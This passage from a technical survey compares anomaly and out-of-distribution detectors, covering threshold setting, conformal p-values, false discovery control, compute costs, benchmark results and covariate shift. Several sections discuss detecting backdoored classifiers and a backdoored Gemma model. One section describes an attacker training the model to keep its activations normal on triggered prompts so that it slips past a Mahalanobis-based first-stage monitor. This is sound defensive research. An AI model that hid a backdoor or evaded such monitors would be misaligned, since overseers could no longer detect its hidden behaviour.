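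Images with a different trigger did almost no harm. Keenan and colleagues explain that these images engage a different mechanism, so they don't make the triggered test images look more normal. But the classifier had learned only one backdoor, so the second trigger, which slightly warped the image, may have acted as an ordinary distortion.

A user who knows the true labels can remove most triggered images by discarding every trusted image that the model misclassifies. This doesn't work when the model reaches the right answer through an unusual process, and it doesn't remove noisy images, which can also weaken the detector.

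### Choosing a threshold

The usual approach is to score a held-out set of normal examples and put the threshold at a low quantile of their scores. With 1,000 examples, a threshold just above the 50th-lowest score flags 5% of them. These examples must not belong to the reference set, because a reference example has a correlation of 1 with itself and a nearest-neighbour distance of 0, so it looks more normal than a new input would.

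Keenan and colleagues suggest either this approach or a threshold that is updated from running statistics of the incoming scores. A fixed threshold can become unsuitable when the data shift, but a moving one may stop flagging anomalies if they become common.

A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but the user still has to find it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem by testing each of 24 combinations of dataset, network and detector against nine threats, including new classes, blur and adversarial attacks. The detectors had to reject wrong predictions, whether or not the input was OOD.

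Thresholds worked best when Dang and colleagues tuned them on ID data together with examples of the threat used in the test. This is rarely possible in practice, since a detector is supposed to catch unforeseen threats. Thresholds tuned on ID data and examples of the other eight threats did no better than those tuned on ID data alone, and sometimes did worse.

ID data can serve for tuning because the classifier gets some of it wrong. Dang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised

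g-mean = √(share of wrong predictions rejected × share of correct predictions accepted).

This balanced the two kinds of error better than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions. It caught more wrong predictions but also raised more false alarms. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) also used misclassified ID examples as a substitute for OOD data, and found that the resulting threshold was stricter than the best one for OOD inputs.

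Ferreira and colleagues use the classifier's mistakes to set a separate threshold for each class. They measure the distances among correctly classified examples, and from those examples to misclassified ones. The threshold is the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in the range where the two sets of distances overlap. If the overlap contained only the distances 4 and 5, the threshold would be 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. The method needs no manual tuning, but it doesn't let the user choose a false-alarm rate.

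### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value turns any score into a test with a known limit on false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start with n normal examples that played no part in building the score, called the calibration set. For a new input x, with low scores indicating abnormal inputs,

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration examples with a score ≤ score(x)) / (n + 1).

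Suppose the calibration set has n = 99 examples, and two of them score as low as the new input or lower. Then p = (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03, and a detector that flags p-values of 0.05 or less raises an alarm. This rule is the quantile threshold with a small correction for the size of the calibration set.

If x is normal, then for any α between 0 and 1,

P(p(x) ≤ α) ≤ α.

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Exchangeability makes the new input's score equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so without ties p is equally likely to be 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The false-alarm guarantee holds even for a useless score, but such a score would miss most anomalies.

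Exchangeability fails if the classifier was trained on the calibration examples but not on the new input, or if the data have shifted since calibration. *ConfHit* (2026) mentions extensions of the method to covariate shift.

With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples. Fifty trusted images may therefore be enough for a high AUROC but too few to set a strict threshold.

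The guarantee is also an average over all possible calibration sets. The actual false-alarm rate varies from set to set, following a beta distribution with parameters l and n + 1 − l, where l is (n + 1)α rounded down. With α = 10%, the rate's standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for n = 100 and 0.75 for n = 1,600. Bates and colleagues therefore give adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With n = 1,000, one such adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, which makes anomalies harder to detect.

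Anomalies hidden in the calibration set usually make the detector flag too few inputs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration examples are anomalies, and they all score lower than the normal examples. A threshold meant to flag 1% of normal inputs is then set at about the tenth-lowest score, which belongs to an anomaly, so the detector misses most new anomalies like these. The hidden anomalies move the threshold without changing how the score ranks inputs, unlike anomalies in the reference set.

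In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured the effect with nearest-neighbour distances on CIFAR-10 and six OOD datasets. When 5% of the calibration examples were anomalies and the target false-alarm rate was 1%, the actual rate was only 0.4%, and removing all the anomalies would have nearly doubled the detection rate. Deleting the most abnormal 5% of calibration examples also removed normal ones and raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%. Having someone label the 50 most abnormal examples, then deleting only the real anomalies, raised the detection rate by 79% and kept the false-alarm rate below the target, at 0.8%.

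### Base rates

When anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal inputs raises 90 true alarms and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real.

In general, if a share b of inputs are anomalous, the detector catches a share d of them, and it flags a share f of normal inputs, then

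share of alarms that are real = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f].

Half of the alarms in the example would be real only if f fell to about 0.9% with no loss of detection. AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on b, so neither reveals this problem. The g-mean doesn't depend on b either, so a threshold that maximises it may produce far too many false alarms when anomalies are rare.

A user can instead limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, called the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m inputs:

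1. Compute a p-value for each input and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

To flag 100 of 10,000 inputs with q = 10%, the 100th-smallest p-value must be at most 100 × 0.1/10,000 = 0.001. That requires at least 999 calibration examples. Flagging a single anomaly in the same batch would require a p-value of at most 0.00001, and so at least 99,999 calibration examples.

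All the p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set, so they are not independent. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works with this kind of dependence, again on average over calibration sets. Other procedures can fail, including Fisher's method, which combines the p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies. With large samples and three test inputs for every calibration example, a Fisher test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate flags 20.5% of clean batches.

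### Storage and running time

Comparison methods differ widely in how much they store. The rough calculations below are for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, about 25 million weights and 1,000 classes.

| Detector | What it stores | Quantity of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Class means and one covariance matrix | 6 million |
| Nearest neighbour, 1% of training images | Feature vectors | 25 million |
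| Nearest neighbour, all training images | Feature vectors | 2.5 billion |
| GradPCA, last layer | Up to one gradient-sized vector per class | 2 billion |
| Loss correlation, 250 draws | Perturbed copies of the network | 6 billion |

The last row applies if the detector scores inputs as they arrive. If it instead scores a whole batch during sampling, it doesn't need to store the copies.

GradPCA computes a gradient for each input, but Seleznova and colleagues report that when inputs were batched, it ran about as fast as softmax confidence on CIFAR and processed more than 100 ImageNet images per second.

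Loss correlation is slower, with one pass per draw of the weights. Keenan and colleagues measured these times on one H100 graphics card:

| Model | Detector | Time per input |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | STRIP | 3 ms |
| ResNet-18 | Loss correlation, 2,000 draws | 120 ms |
| ResNet-18 | Loss correlation, 250 draws | about 15 ms |
| Gemma 2-2B | Activation methods | about 0.1 s |
| Gemma 2-2B | Loss correlation, 1,000 draws | 12 s |
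| Llama 3.1 8B | Loss correlation, 1,000 draws | 26 s |

For the image classifier, results were unstable below 100 draws and levelled off after about 250. The times are averages over large batches, which spread the time spent sampling the weights across many inputs. At these rates, 10,000 images would take 20 minutes with 2,000 draws, while 10,000 prompts would take about 33 hours for Gemma and 72 hours for Llama.

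### Screening in two stages

To reduce computation, Keenan and colleagues propose running a lightweight activation detector on every input and using loss correlation only on the inputs it flags. The activation detector should flag inputs readily, because loss correlation can clear false alarms but cannot catch anomalies that the first detector misses.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are anomalous, and the first detector catches 95 of them while flagging 20% of the normal ones. It passes 95 + 1,980 = 2,075 prompts to the second detector. With the Gemma timings, both stages together take about 7 hours instead of 33. If the second detector flags 95% of the anomalies and 1% of the normal prompts it receives, it raises about 90 true alarms and 20 false ones, so 82% of its alarms are true.

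This calculation assumes that the two detectors make independent errors. Keenan and colleagues expect loss correlations to add information that activations lack, but they leave measuring the overlap to future work. If both detectors wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless prompts, more false alarms will pass the second stage.

The savings also depend on the first detector being reasonably good. When Gemma's backdoor depended on a person's occupation, Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of only 0.581. If the scores of normal and triggered prompts followed normal distributions with equal variance, catching 95% of triggered prompts would mean passing on about 91% of normal ones, which would save little.

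An attacker can also target the first stage. Keenan and colleagues trained another Gemma model with a penalty that kept the Mahalanobis distances of its activations normal on triggered prompts. The AUROC was 0.660 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.910 for TED (the best of the four activation methods), and 1.000 for loss correlation. A first stage based on the Mahalanobis distance would therefore miss many triggered prompts that loss correlation could have caught, unless it also passed on most normal prompts.

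## Accuracy compared with softmax confidence and density-based detectors

Comparing an input with known examples takes more storage or computation than softmax confidence, so it needs to be more accurate to be worth using. It is often more accurate on standard OOD benchmarks, but the margin depends heavily on the network and the test images.

### Loss correlation on OpenOOD

Keenan and colleagues tested their loss-correlation detector on OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used 1,000 held-out images as the trusted set and the training images to guide the weight perturbations. The table gives the AUROCs.

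| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss correlation, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
| Loss correlation, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.793 |
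| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 |

For this test they changed what the detector records after each perturbation. With backdoors, it records the loss on the predicted label. Keenan and colleagues expected the classifier to spread its probabilities more widely on OOD inputs, so here they measured how far the whole distribution moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

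D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c),

where p_c is the probability of class c at the trained weights and q_c is its probability at the perturbed weights. Suppose a perturbation changes the probabilities from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The loss on the predicted class stays at 0.51, so the original detector would record no change, but the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.22.

The online version compares these traces by their concordance, which also depends on how large the traces are. Inputs with uncertain predictions probably have larger and more variable traces, so some of the detector's accuracy may come from the same uncertainty that softmax confidence measures.

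The online version had a lower AUROC than the nearest-neighbour distance in all four columns. It beat softmax confidence and energy only on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100. The same approach did much better on backdoors, possibly because an attacker installs a backdoor as a separate mechanism, whereas a photograph of an unfamiliar object may activate many of the same features as familiar ones.

The offline version had the highest far-OOD AUROC on both datasets, but it scores the whole test set at once, while the other detectors score each image separately. As with backdoors, this advantage would probably shrink in real use, where OOD inputs may be rarer and more varied. Even on the benchmark, the offline version's near-OOD AUROC was lower than the online version's, by 0.013 for CIFAR-10 and 0.028 for CIFAR-100.

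Several gaps in the table are only a few thousandths, and Keenan and colleagues give no error bars. The ranking of softmax confidence, energy and nearest neighbour on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100 is therefore uncertain.

### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

Seleznova and colleagues tested detectors on two networks for each of three in-distribution datasets. One network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuned on the in-distribution dataset, while the other was trained on that dataset alone. They chose the two networks for each dataset to have similar architectures and accuracy.

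The table gives AUROCs averaged over six OOD sets for the CIFAR networks and four for the ImageNet networks. DICE, included for comparison, removes the less important weights from the last layer before computing an output score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, pretrained | CIFAR-10, from scratch | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CIFAR-100, from scratch | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
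| Softmax confidence | 0.862 | 0.906 | 0.821 | 0.821 | 0.617 | 0.715 |
| Energy | 0.780 | 0.909 | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.676 | 0.839 |
| DICE | 0.347 | 0.887 | 0.932 | 0.828 | 0.706 | 0.917 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.904 | 0.907 | 0.837 | 0.747 | 0.436 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.990 | 0.941 | 0.922 | 0.839 | 0.730 | 0.613 |
| GradPCA | 0.960 | 0.929 | 0.940 | 0.818–0.875 | 0.821 | 0.902 |
| GradOrth | 0.797 | 0.920 | 0.929 | 0.855 | 0.661 | 0.903 |
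| GAIA-Z | 0.735 | 0.971 | 0.640 | 0.886 | 0.687 | 0.727 |

(GradPCA's range for CIFAR-100 covers three pairs of late layers, each used separately. The other GradPCA figures are for the default version.)

On all three pretrained networks, both feature distances beat softmax confidence and energy. The nearest-neighbour distance led energy by 0.21 on CIFAR-10, 0.07 on CIFAR-100 and 0.05 on ImageNet. On the networks trained from scratch, it still led energy by 0.03 on CIFAR-10, but it only matched energy on CIFAR-100 and trailed it by 0.23 on ImageNet.

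Seleznova and colleagues conclude that comparison methods work best on pretrained features, while methods that look for abnormal outputs or activations work best on networks trained from scratch. They suggest that general-purpose features suppress the irregularities the latter methods look for, but they don't test this directly. The networks in each pair also differ in more than pretraining. For ImageNet, the pretrained network has 101 layers and the other has 50, so some of the difference in results may come from size.

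The finding fits Müller and Hein's earlier result that the Mahalanobis distance improved when the same architecture was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, but it is not a general rule. In another test, Seleznova and colleagues used a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Energy had an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.884 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.883 for the Mahalanobis distance. Both distances still beat softmax confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.838.

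### How consistent GradPCA is

GradPCA has a mean AUROC of 0.910 over the five networks for which the table gives its default result, compared with 0.842 for GradOrth, 0.839 for the nearest-neighbour distance, 0.812 for energy, 0.796 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.784 for softmax confidence. Its lead over the nearest-neighbour distance comes from the ImageNet results. On the three CIFAR networks, the nearest-neighbour distance has the higher mean, 0.951 compared with 0.943.

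Seleznova and colleagues say that GradPCA ranks in the top three in virtually every setting. Their detailed results support this on ImageNet, where it came first on the pretrained network and third on the other, but on CIFAR-10 the default version came fourth on the pretrained network and sixth on the one trained from scratch. GradPCA's main advantage is that it never failed badly. The default version's lowest score was 0.821, while every other detector in the table scored below 0.70 on at least one network.

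GradPCA had the highest AUROC of the nine detectors tested on the pretrained Vision Transformer, 0.914. Combining GradPCA with DICE raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.855 on the pretrained ImageNet network but lowered it from 0.902 to 0.894 on the one trained from scratch.

Seleznova and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD data. The nearest-neighbour distance had the highest AUROC on both networks.

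| Detector | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.857 | 0.839 |
| Energy | 0.788 | 0.815 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.936 | 0.854 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.960 | 0.894 |
| GradPCA | 0.937 | 0.863 |

The nearest-neighbour distance was the best of these methods on near-OOD data in three CIFAR-10 tests, including OpenOOD's. In the OpenOOD results for CIFAR-100, however, softmax confidence and energy were slightly ahead.

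### What the averages hide

An average over several OOD sets can hide a complete failure on some of them. These are the AUROCs on each set for the ImageNet network trained from scratch. Places and SUN contain scenes, and iNaturalist contains plants and animals.

| Detector | Places | SUN | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.673 | 0.679 | 0.839 | 0.669 |
| Energy | 0.789 | 0.813 | 0.944 | 0.808 |
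| Mahalanobis distance | 0.306 | 0.285 | 0.233 | 0.919 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.510 | 0.518 | 0.488 | 0.936 |
| GradPCA | 0.818 | 0.872 | 0.958 | 0.961 |

On textures, both feature distances were much better than energy. On the other three sets, the nearest-neighbour distance was close to chance and the Mahalanobis distance usually ranked OOD images as more normal than ID images. The feature distances would have done better than energy on a benchmark of mainly textures and worse on one of mainly scenes.

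The below-chance results may come from short feature vectors, which the Mahalanobis distance handles poorly, a problem that normalisation can fix. Seleznova and colleagues did not test the normalised version, so their results don't show how well a Mahalanobis detector could do on these networks.

Pretraining helped most on iNaturalist, where the pretrained network reached an AUROC of 0.921 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.909 with the nearest-neighbour distance. The improvement on iNaturalist accounts for more than half of the Mahalanobis distance's average gain. The pretrained network may have learned to distinguish kinds of plants and animals that ImageNet-1K lacks.

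The ranking of detectors can also depend on the metric. For the CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch, the nearest-neighbour distance had a higher AUROC than energy (0.941 compared with 0.909) but a worse FPR95 (35.9% compared with 31.0%). Softmax confidence had almost the same AUROC as energy, but its FPR95 was 47.2%. A user who must accept 95% of normal inputs would therefore choose energy over the nearest-neighbour distance on this network.

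### Stronger detectors based on the output

Softmax confidence and plain energy are old baselines, so a comparison method that beats them may still be less accurate than other detectors based on the classifier's output. In *Catalyst*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) tested newer energy-based detectors that modify the network's features or weights before computing the score. ReAct caps unusually large activations, and SCALE rescales them.

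Catalyst multiplies the energy score by a factor computed from the last convolutional layer. For each feature, this layer produces a small grid of activations, which the network normally averages into one number. One version of Catalyst instead takes the largest activation in each grid, caps it at a fixed limit, and adds up the results. If two grids have maxima of 3 and 8 and the limit is 5, the factor is 3 + 5 = 8, and an energy score of 10 becomes 80. Catalyst can also be combined with ReAct.

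The table gives average FPR95, so lower is better. The Catalyst column gives results for the version that uses the largest activation, combined with ReAct.

| ID data and network | Softmax confidence | Energy | ReAct | DICE | SCALE | Catalyst with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 58.3% | 35.5% | 29.8% | 31.0% | 21.1% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-101 | 45.4% | 22.4% | 17.1% | 14.5% | 19.9% | 8.4% |
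| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 79.9% | 70.2% | 57.8% | 55.7% | 48.1% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-101 | 77.5% | 58.9% | 52.9% | 41.0% | 38.3% | 28.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 64.8% | 57.5% | 30.8% | 35.7% | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 | 70.5% | 58.9% | 48.9% | 41.1% | 34.3% | 29.3% |

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the best of these methods cut FPR95 to less than a third of that of softmax confidence, without storing any reference examples. Claims that comparison methods are more accurate should therefore be tested against this group too. Hassan and colleagues report that Catalyst also improves detection by nearest-neighbour distance, so the two approaches can complement each other.

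Hassan and colleagues report their main gains as relative reductions in FPR95. For CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the reduction is 32.87%, from 19.65% for ReAct combined with DICE to 13.19%, or 6.5 percentage points. On near-OOD data, with CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, they found only marginal gains over SCALE, and they attribute this to the similarity of the two datasets' last-layer features.

The ranking of the newer methods also depends on the architecture. SCALE beat DICE on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 but lost to it with DenseNet-101. ReAct beat DICE on ImageNet with ResNet-50 but lost to it with MobileNet-v2. Catalyst combined with ReAct performed best on every network in the table, but these results come only from its developers, who also chose which image statistics to present.

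### Architecture, settings and random seed

Seleznova et al. and Hassan et al. took their OOD images for CIFAR from the same six sources, so their results show roughly how much the network alone can affect accuracy, although the exact images and training methods may differ. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC of energy was 0.780 on the pretrained ResNetV2-50, 0.909 on ResNet-34, 0.942 on ResNet-18 and 0.954 on DenseNet-101. The AUROC of softmax confidence varied less, from 0.862 to 0.924. Energy did worse than softmax confidence on ResNetV2-50 but better on the other three networks.

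Default settings may cause some failures. Seleznova and colleagues kept the settings of the earlier detectors fixed across all their networks. DICE used a setting known to work well on ImageNet, and it ranked first on the ImageNet network trained from scratch, but its AUROC was 0.347 on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network. ReAct had an AUROC of 0.210 on the CIFAR-100 network trained from scratch, whereas Hassan and colleagues, who followed the original procedures for choosing settings, obtained 0.880 with ReAct on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18. The two networks differ, so settings may not explain the whole gap. The results with fixed settings still show how the detectors perform when a user doesn't adjust them.

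Seleznova and colleagues cite Tajwar and colleagues, who noted in 2021 that detectors perform inconsistently, and more recent work showing that the random seed used in training can matter. To test this for GradPCA, they trained VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with ten seeds. The networks had nearly identical accuracy, but GradPCA's average AUROC ranged from 0.862 to 0.898, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. Average FPR95 ranged from 53.9% to 64.3%. On SVHN alone, FPR95 ranged from 37.1% to 64.9%.

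Seleznova and colleagues describe this variation as mild, but it is larger than many of the gaps between detectors. Those gaps may still be meaningful, because when two detectors score the same network, a good or bad seed may raise or lower both AUROCs together, leaving their difference unchanged. Measuring how often the ranking changes would require testing several detectors on all ten networks, and Seleznova and colleagues tested only GradPCA.

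The choice of reference examples seems to matter less than the seed. On the pretrained CIFAR-100 network, the average AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.0025 across three runs of the nearest-neighbour detector, each with a different random sample of 10,000 training images.

### Density models

Neither Keenan and colleagues nor Seleznova and colleagues include a generative density model, such as Glow, in their comparisons. The closest available comparison combines results from different studies that used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data. Kim and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.064 for the likelihood of a flow trained on pixels. On Seleznova and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, which came from a public library and had no pretraining, the AUROC was 0.940 for softmax confidence, 0.952 for energy, 0.943 for the nearest-neighbour distance and 0.876 for the Mahalanobis distance.

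Differences in study setup alone are unlikely to explain a gap this large. But SVHN is the best-known case where pixel likelihood fails, so the gap on other data may be much smaller. These figures also don't cover corrected likelihood scores, such as those that adjust for image complexity.

The tables allow a direct comparison for densities fitted to a classifier's features, because the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances are both density estimates. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance ranges from 0.984 on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network to 0.436 on the ImageNet network trained from scratch. The nearest-neighbour distance did better on both networks. Whether density works as a detection score therefore depends heavily on the features and on the shape of the fitted distribution.

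### Which differences hold across studies

Together, the comparisons by Keenan and colleagues and by Seleznova and colleagues give 13 average AUROCs for each of the four standard detectors: four from OpenOOD, six from the paired networks, one from the Vision Transformer and two from the near-OOD test. GradPCA has eight, counting only its default version. Hassan and colleagues add eight comparisons of energy with softmax confidence, which include two ImageNet networks not shown above.

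| Comparison | How often the first detector had the higher AUROC |
|---|---|
| Energy against softmax confidence | 17 of 21 |
| Nearest neighbour against softmax confidence | 11 of 13 |
| Nearest neighbour against energy | 9 of 13 |
| Mahalanobis distance against softmax confidence | 7 of 13 |
| Nearest neighbour against Mahalanobis distance | 12 of 13 |
| GradPCA against softmax confidence | 8 of 8 |
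| GradPCA against energy | 8 of 8 |
| GradPCA against nearest neighbour | 4 of 8 |

These counts are only a rough guide, because many of the tests share networks or OOD images, and a win by 0.001 counts as much as one by 0.2.

Nearest-neighbour distance outperforms softmax confidence fairly consistently. It did worse in two comparisons, by 0.001 on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100 and by 0.10 on the ImageNet network trained from scratch. Its advantage over energy is less reliable and disappears on that ImageNet network and on the Vision Transformer. Energy did worse than softmax confidence in four comparisons, all on CIFAR-10 and three of them on near-OOD data.

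GradPCA beat both output scores in every comparison, but all eight results come from its developers. GradPCA and the nearest-neighbour distance each won four of their eight comparisons, so the results don't show that gradients are generally better than activations for comparing inputs.

The nearest-neighbour distance almost always beat the Mahalanobis distance in these tests, but Müller and Hein found the opposite ranking on their 44 ImageNet models.

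## Failures under distribution shift

Benchmarks usually take their in-distribution test images from the same source as the training data, so they provide little information about how a detector behaves when familiar objects look different. In real use, a detector may flag inputs that the classifier handles well. It may also accept an unfamiliar object because the classifier relies on features that the object shares with known ones.

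### Known classes that look different

A comparison with known examples can respond to differences unrelated to class, such as lighting or style. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this effect by adding covariate-shifted images to the in-distribution side of the test. OpenOOD later included their "full-spectrum" setting for ImageNet.

In one digit benchmark, a small network learned to classify MNIST's handwritten digits. The ID test set combined 10,000 MNIST digits with 9,298 handwritten digits from USPS and 26,032 house numbers from SVHN. One of the OOD sets was notMNIST, which contains letters on a plain background similar to MNIST's. With only MNIST digits as ID data, softmax confidence separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 0.888. Adding the USPS and SVHN digits lowered this to 0.325, so a letter usually received higher confidence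 than a digit.

How far AUROC falls depends on the mix of images. USPS and SVHN supplied 78% of the ID test set, and the AUROC for the whole set is a weighted average over its parts:

0.325 = 0.22 × 0.888 + 0.78 × a.

This gives a ≈ 0.17 for the shifted digits alone. If they made up only 10% of the ID images, the overall AUROC would be about 0.82.

Yang and colleagues also tested a detector that makes little use of image content. It fits a density model to the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the network's first layer, which mainly reflect an image's style. With only MNIST as ID data, this detector had an AUROC of 0.998 against notMNIST, so a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that a detector recognises unfamiliar content.

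The problem also affects larger networks. When Zhang and colleagues counted corrupted, restyled and resampled ImageNet images as ID, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 percentage points for most detectors. The table shows softmax confidence, SHE and MOS. SHE compares an input's features with stored features of the training classes, and MOS trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes.

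| Detector | Ordinary ID images | Ordinary and shifted ID images | Shifted ID images alone (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.47 |
| SHE | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.50 |
| MOS | 0.729 | 0.662 | 0.60 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, using the counts of 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 shifted ones. Softmax confidence and SHE rated shifted images of known classes about as abnormal as images of unfamiliar objects.

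*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) introduces a test set that contains new classes but as little covariate shift as possible. Its classes were chosen by hand from ImageNet-21K, leaving out those that were ambiguous in meaning or appearance. The paper found that many modern detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, and that many reported improvements disappear on this test set. Some of the gains on textures and scenes may therefore come from recognising a different kind of picture rather than a new class.

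### Repairs for false alarms

SEM, the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, tries to subtract style from the score. Write φ for the network's last-layer features, n for the style statistics from its first layer, and s for the part of φ that reflects content. If content and style are independent, then p(φ) = p(s) p(n), and therefore

SEM(x) = log p(s) = log p(φ) − log p(n).

Here are four made-up inputs to a digit classifier:

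| Input | log p(φ) | log p(n) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| House number | −40 | −26 | −14 |
| Letter in MNIST style | −30 | −6 | −24 |
| Photograph of a forest | −45 | −30 | −15 |

The density of the last-layer features ranks the house number as more abnormal than the letter, and SEM corrects this. But SEM also discounts the forest's unusual style, which was good evidence that the forest was out of distribution.

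Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to make the style statistics of training images more compact. They tested SEM on digits, CIFAR-10 objects and chest X-rays. They trained the X-ray classifier to recognise COVID-19 using images from the Valencia region of Spain, and took the shifted ID images from two other sources. The table gives full-spectrum AUROCs on near-OOD data.

| Score | Digits: notMNIST | Objects: CIFAR-100 | Chest X-rays: CT scans | Chest X-rays: bone X-rays |
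|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.325 | 0.702 | 0.113 | 0.321 |
| Energy | 0.255 | 0.639 | 0.131 | 0.778 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.791 | 0.721 | 0.812 | 0.787 |
| SEM | 0.967 | 0.747 | 0.995 | 0.950 |

SEM's lead was large on digits and X-rays but small on objects. Its average FPR95 on near-OOD objects was 86.8%, so a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs would still accept most unfamiliar objects. As the forest example suggests, SEM was also less reliable on far-OOD data. With CIFAR-10 photographs as OOD data for the X-ray classifier, SEM had an AUROC of 0.525, compared with 0.771 for the Mahalanobis distance.

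Subtracting the style term accounts for little of the near-OOD improvement on digits. In the fine-tuned network, the density of the last-layer features alone had an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.873, and subtracting the style term raised it to 0.885. The far-OOD average rose more, from 0.608 to 0.697.

Changing how the classifier is trained can also help. Zhang and colleagues found that AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of randomly altered copies of each image, raised SHE's full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet from 0.612 to 0.697, the best result in their tests. The AUROC of softmax confidence rose by only 0.02, and SHE's far-OOD result hardly changed. A simple classifier on top of DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, outperformed a fully supervised network of the same architecture in every OOD test, with or without shifted images.

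In *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) match images with text descriptions of the known classes and of what lies outside them. They report near-OOD gains of 15.26% and 18.88% over existing methods on two full-spectrum benchmarks. However, a detector that relies on a model of images and text reveals less about how an existing classifier treats an input.

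### Whether such alarms are errors

Zhang and colleagues argue that a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog, and they point out that a system that rejects the photo loses the classifier's answer.

That loss matters less if the classifier's answer is wrong. The ImageNet classifier in these tests correctly classified 76.2% of ordinary images but only 54.4% of ordinary and shifted images combined, so its accuracy on the shifted images alone was about 35%. An alarm on any of the other 65% would have stopped a mistake.

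Dang and colleagues instead judged detectors by whether they rejected wrong predictions when comparing thresholds. Suppose the classifier is right on 35 of 100 shifted images, and the detector flags 60 of the 100, including 50 that the classifier gets wrong. Under the full-spectrum rule, all 60 flags are errors. If the aim is to catch mistakes, 50 flags are useful, 10 are false, and the detector misses the other 15 mistakes.

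The second rule makes more sense when a person will handle the rejected inputs. But it makes normality depend on the classifier's accuracy, so the same blurred photo of a dog could be normal for one model and abnormal for another. It also misses correct answers produced by an unusual process, which mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to flag.

Alarms on shifted images that the classifier classifies correctly are errors under both rules, so benchmarks could report them separately. Full-spectrum AUROC combines them with alarms that prevent mistakes, so it probably overstates the practical harm of covariate shift.

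Users may also need to know what caused an alarm. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that even shifts of the same type can call for different interventions, such as denoising. A new class might instead require new labels and retraining. Users can't determine which intervention they need from a single similarity score.

### New classes built from known features

The opposite error occurs when a detector accepts an unfamiliar class. A classifier trained on horses but not mules may respond to a mule's legs, mane and body much as it responds to a horse's. Its activations for the two animals will then be similar, and its gradients and its losses under weight perturbation may be too.

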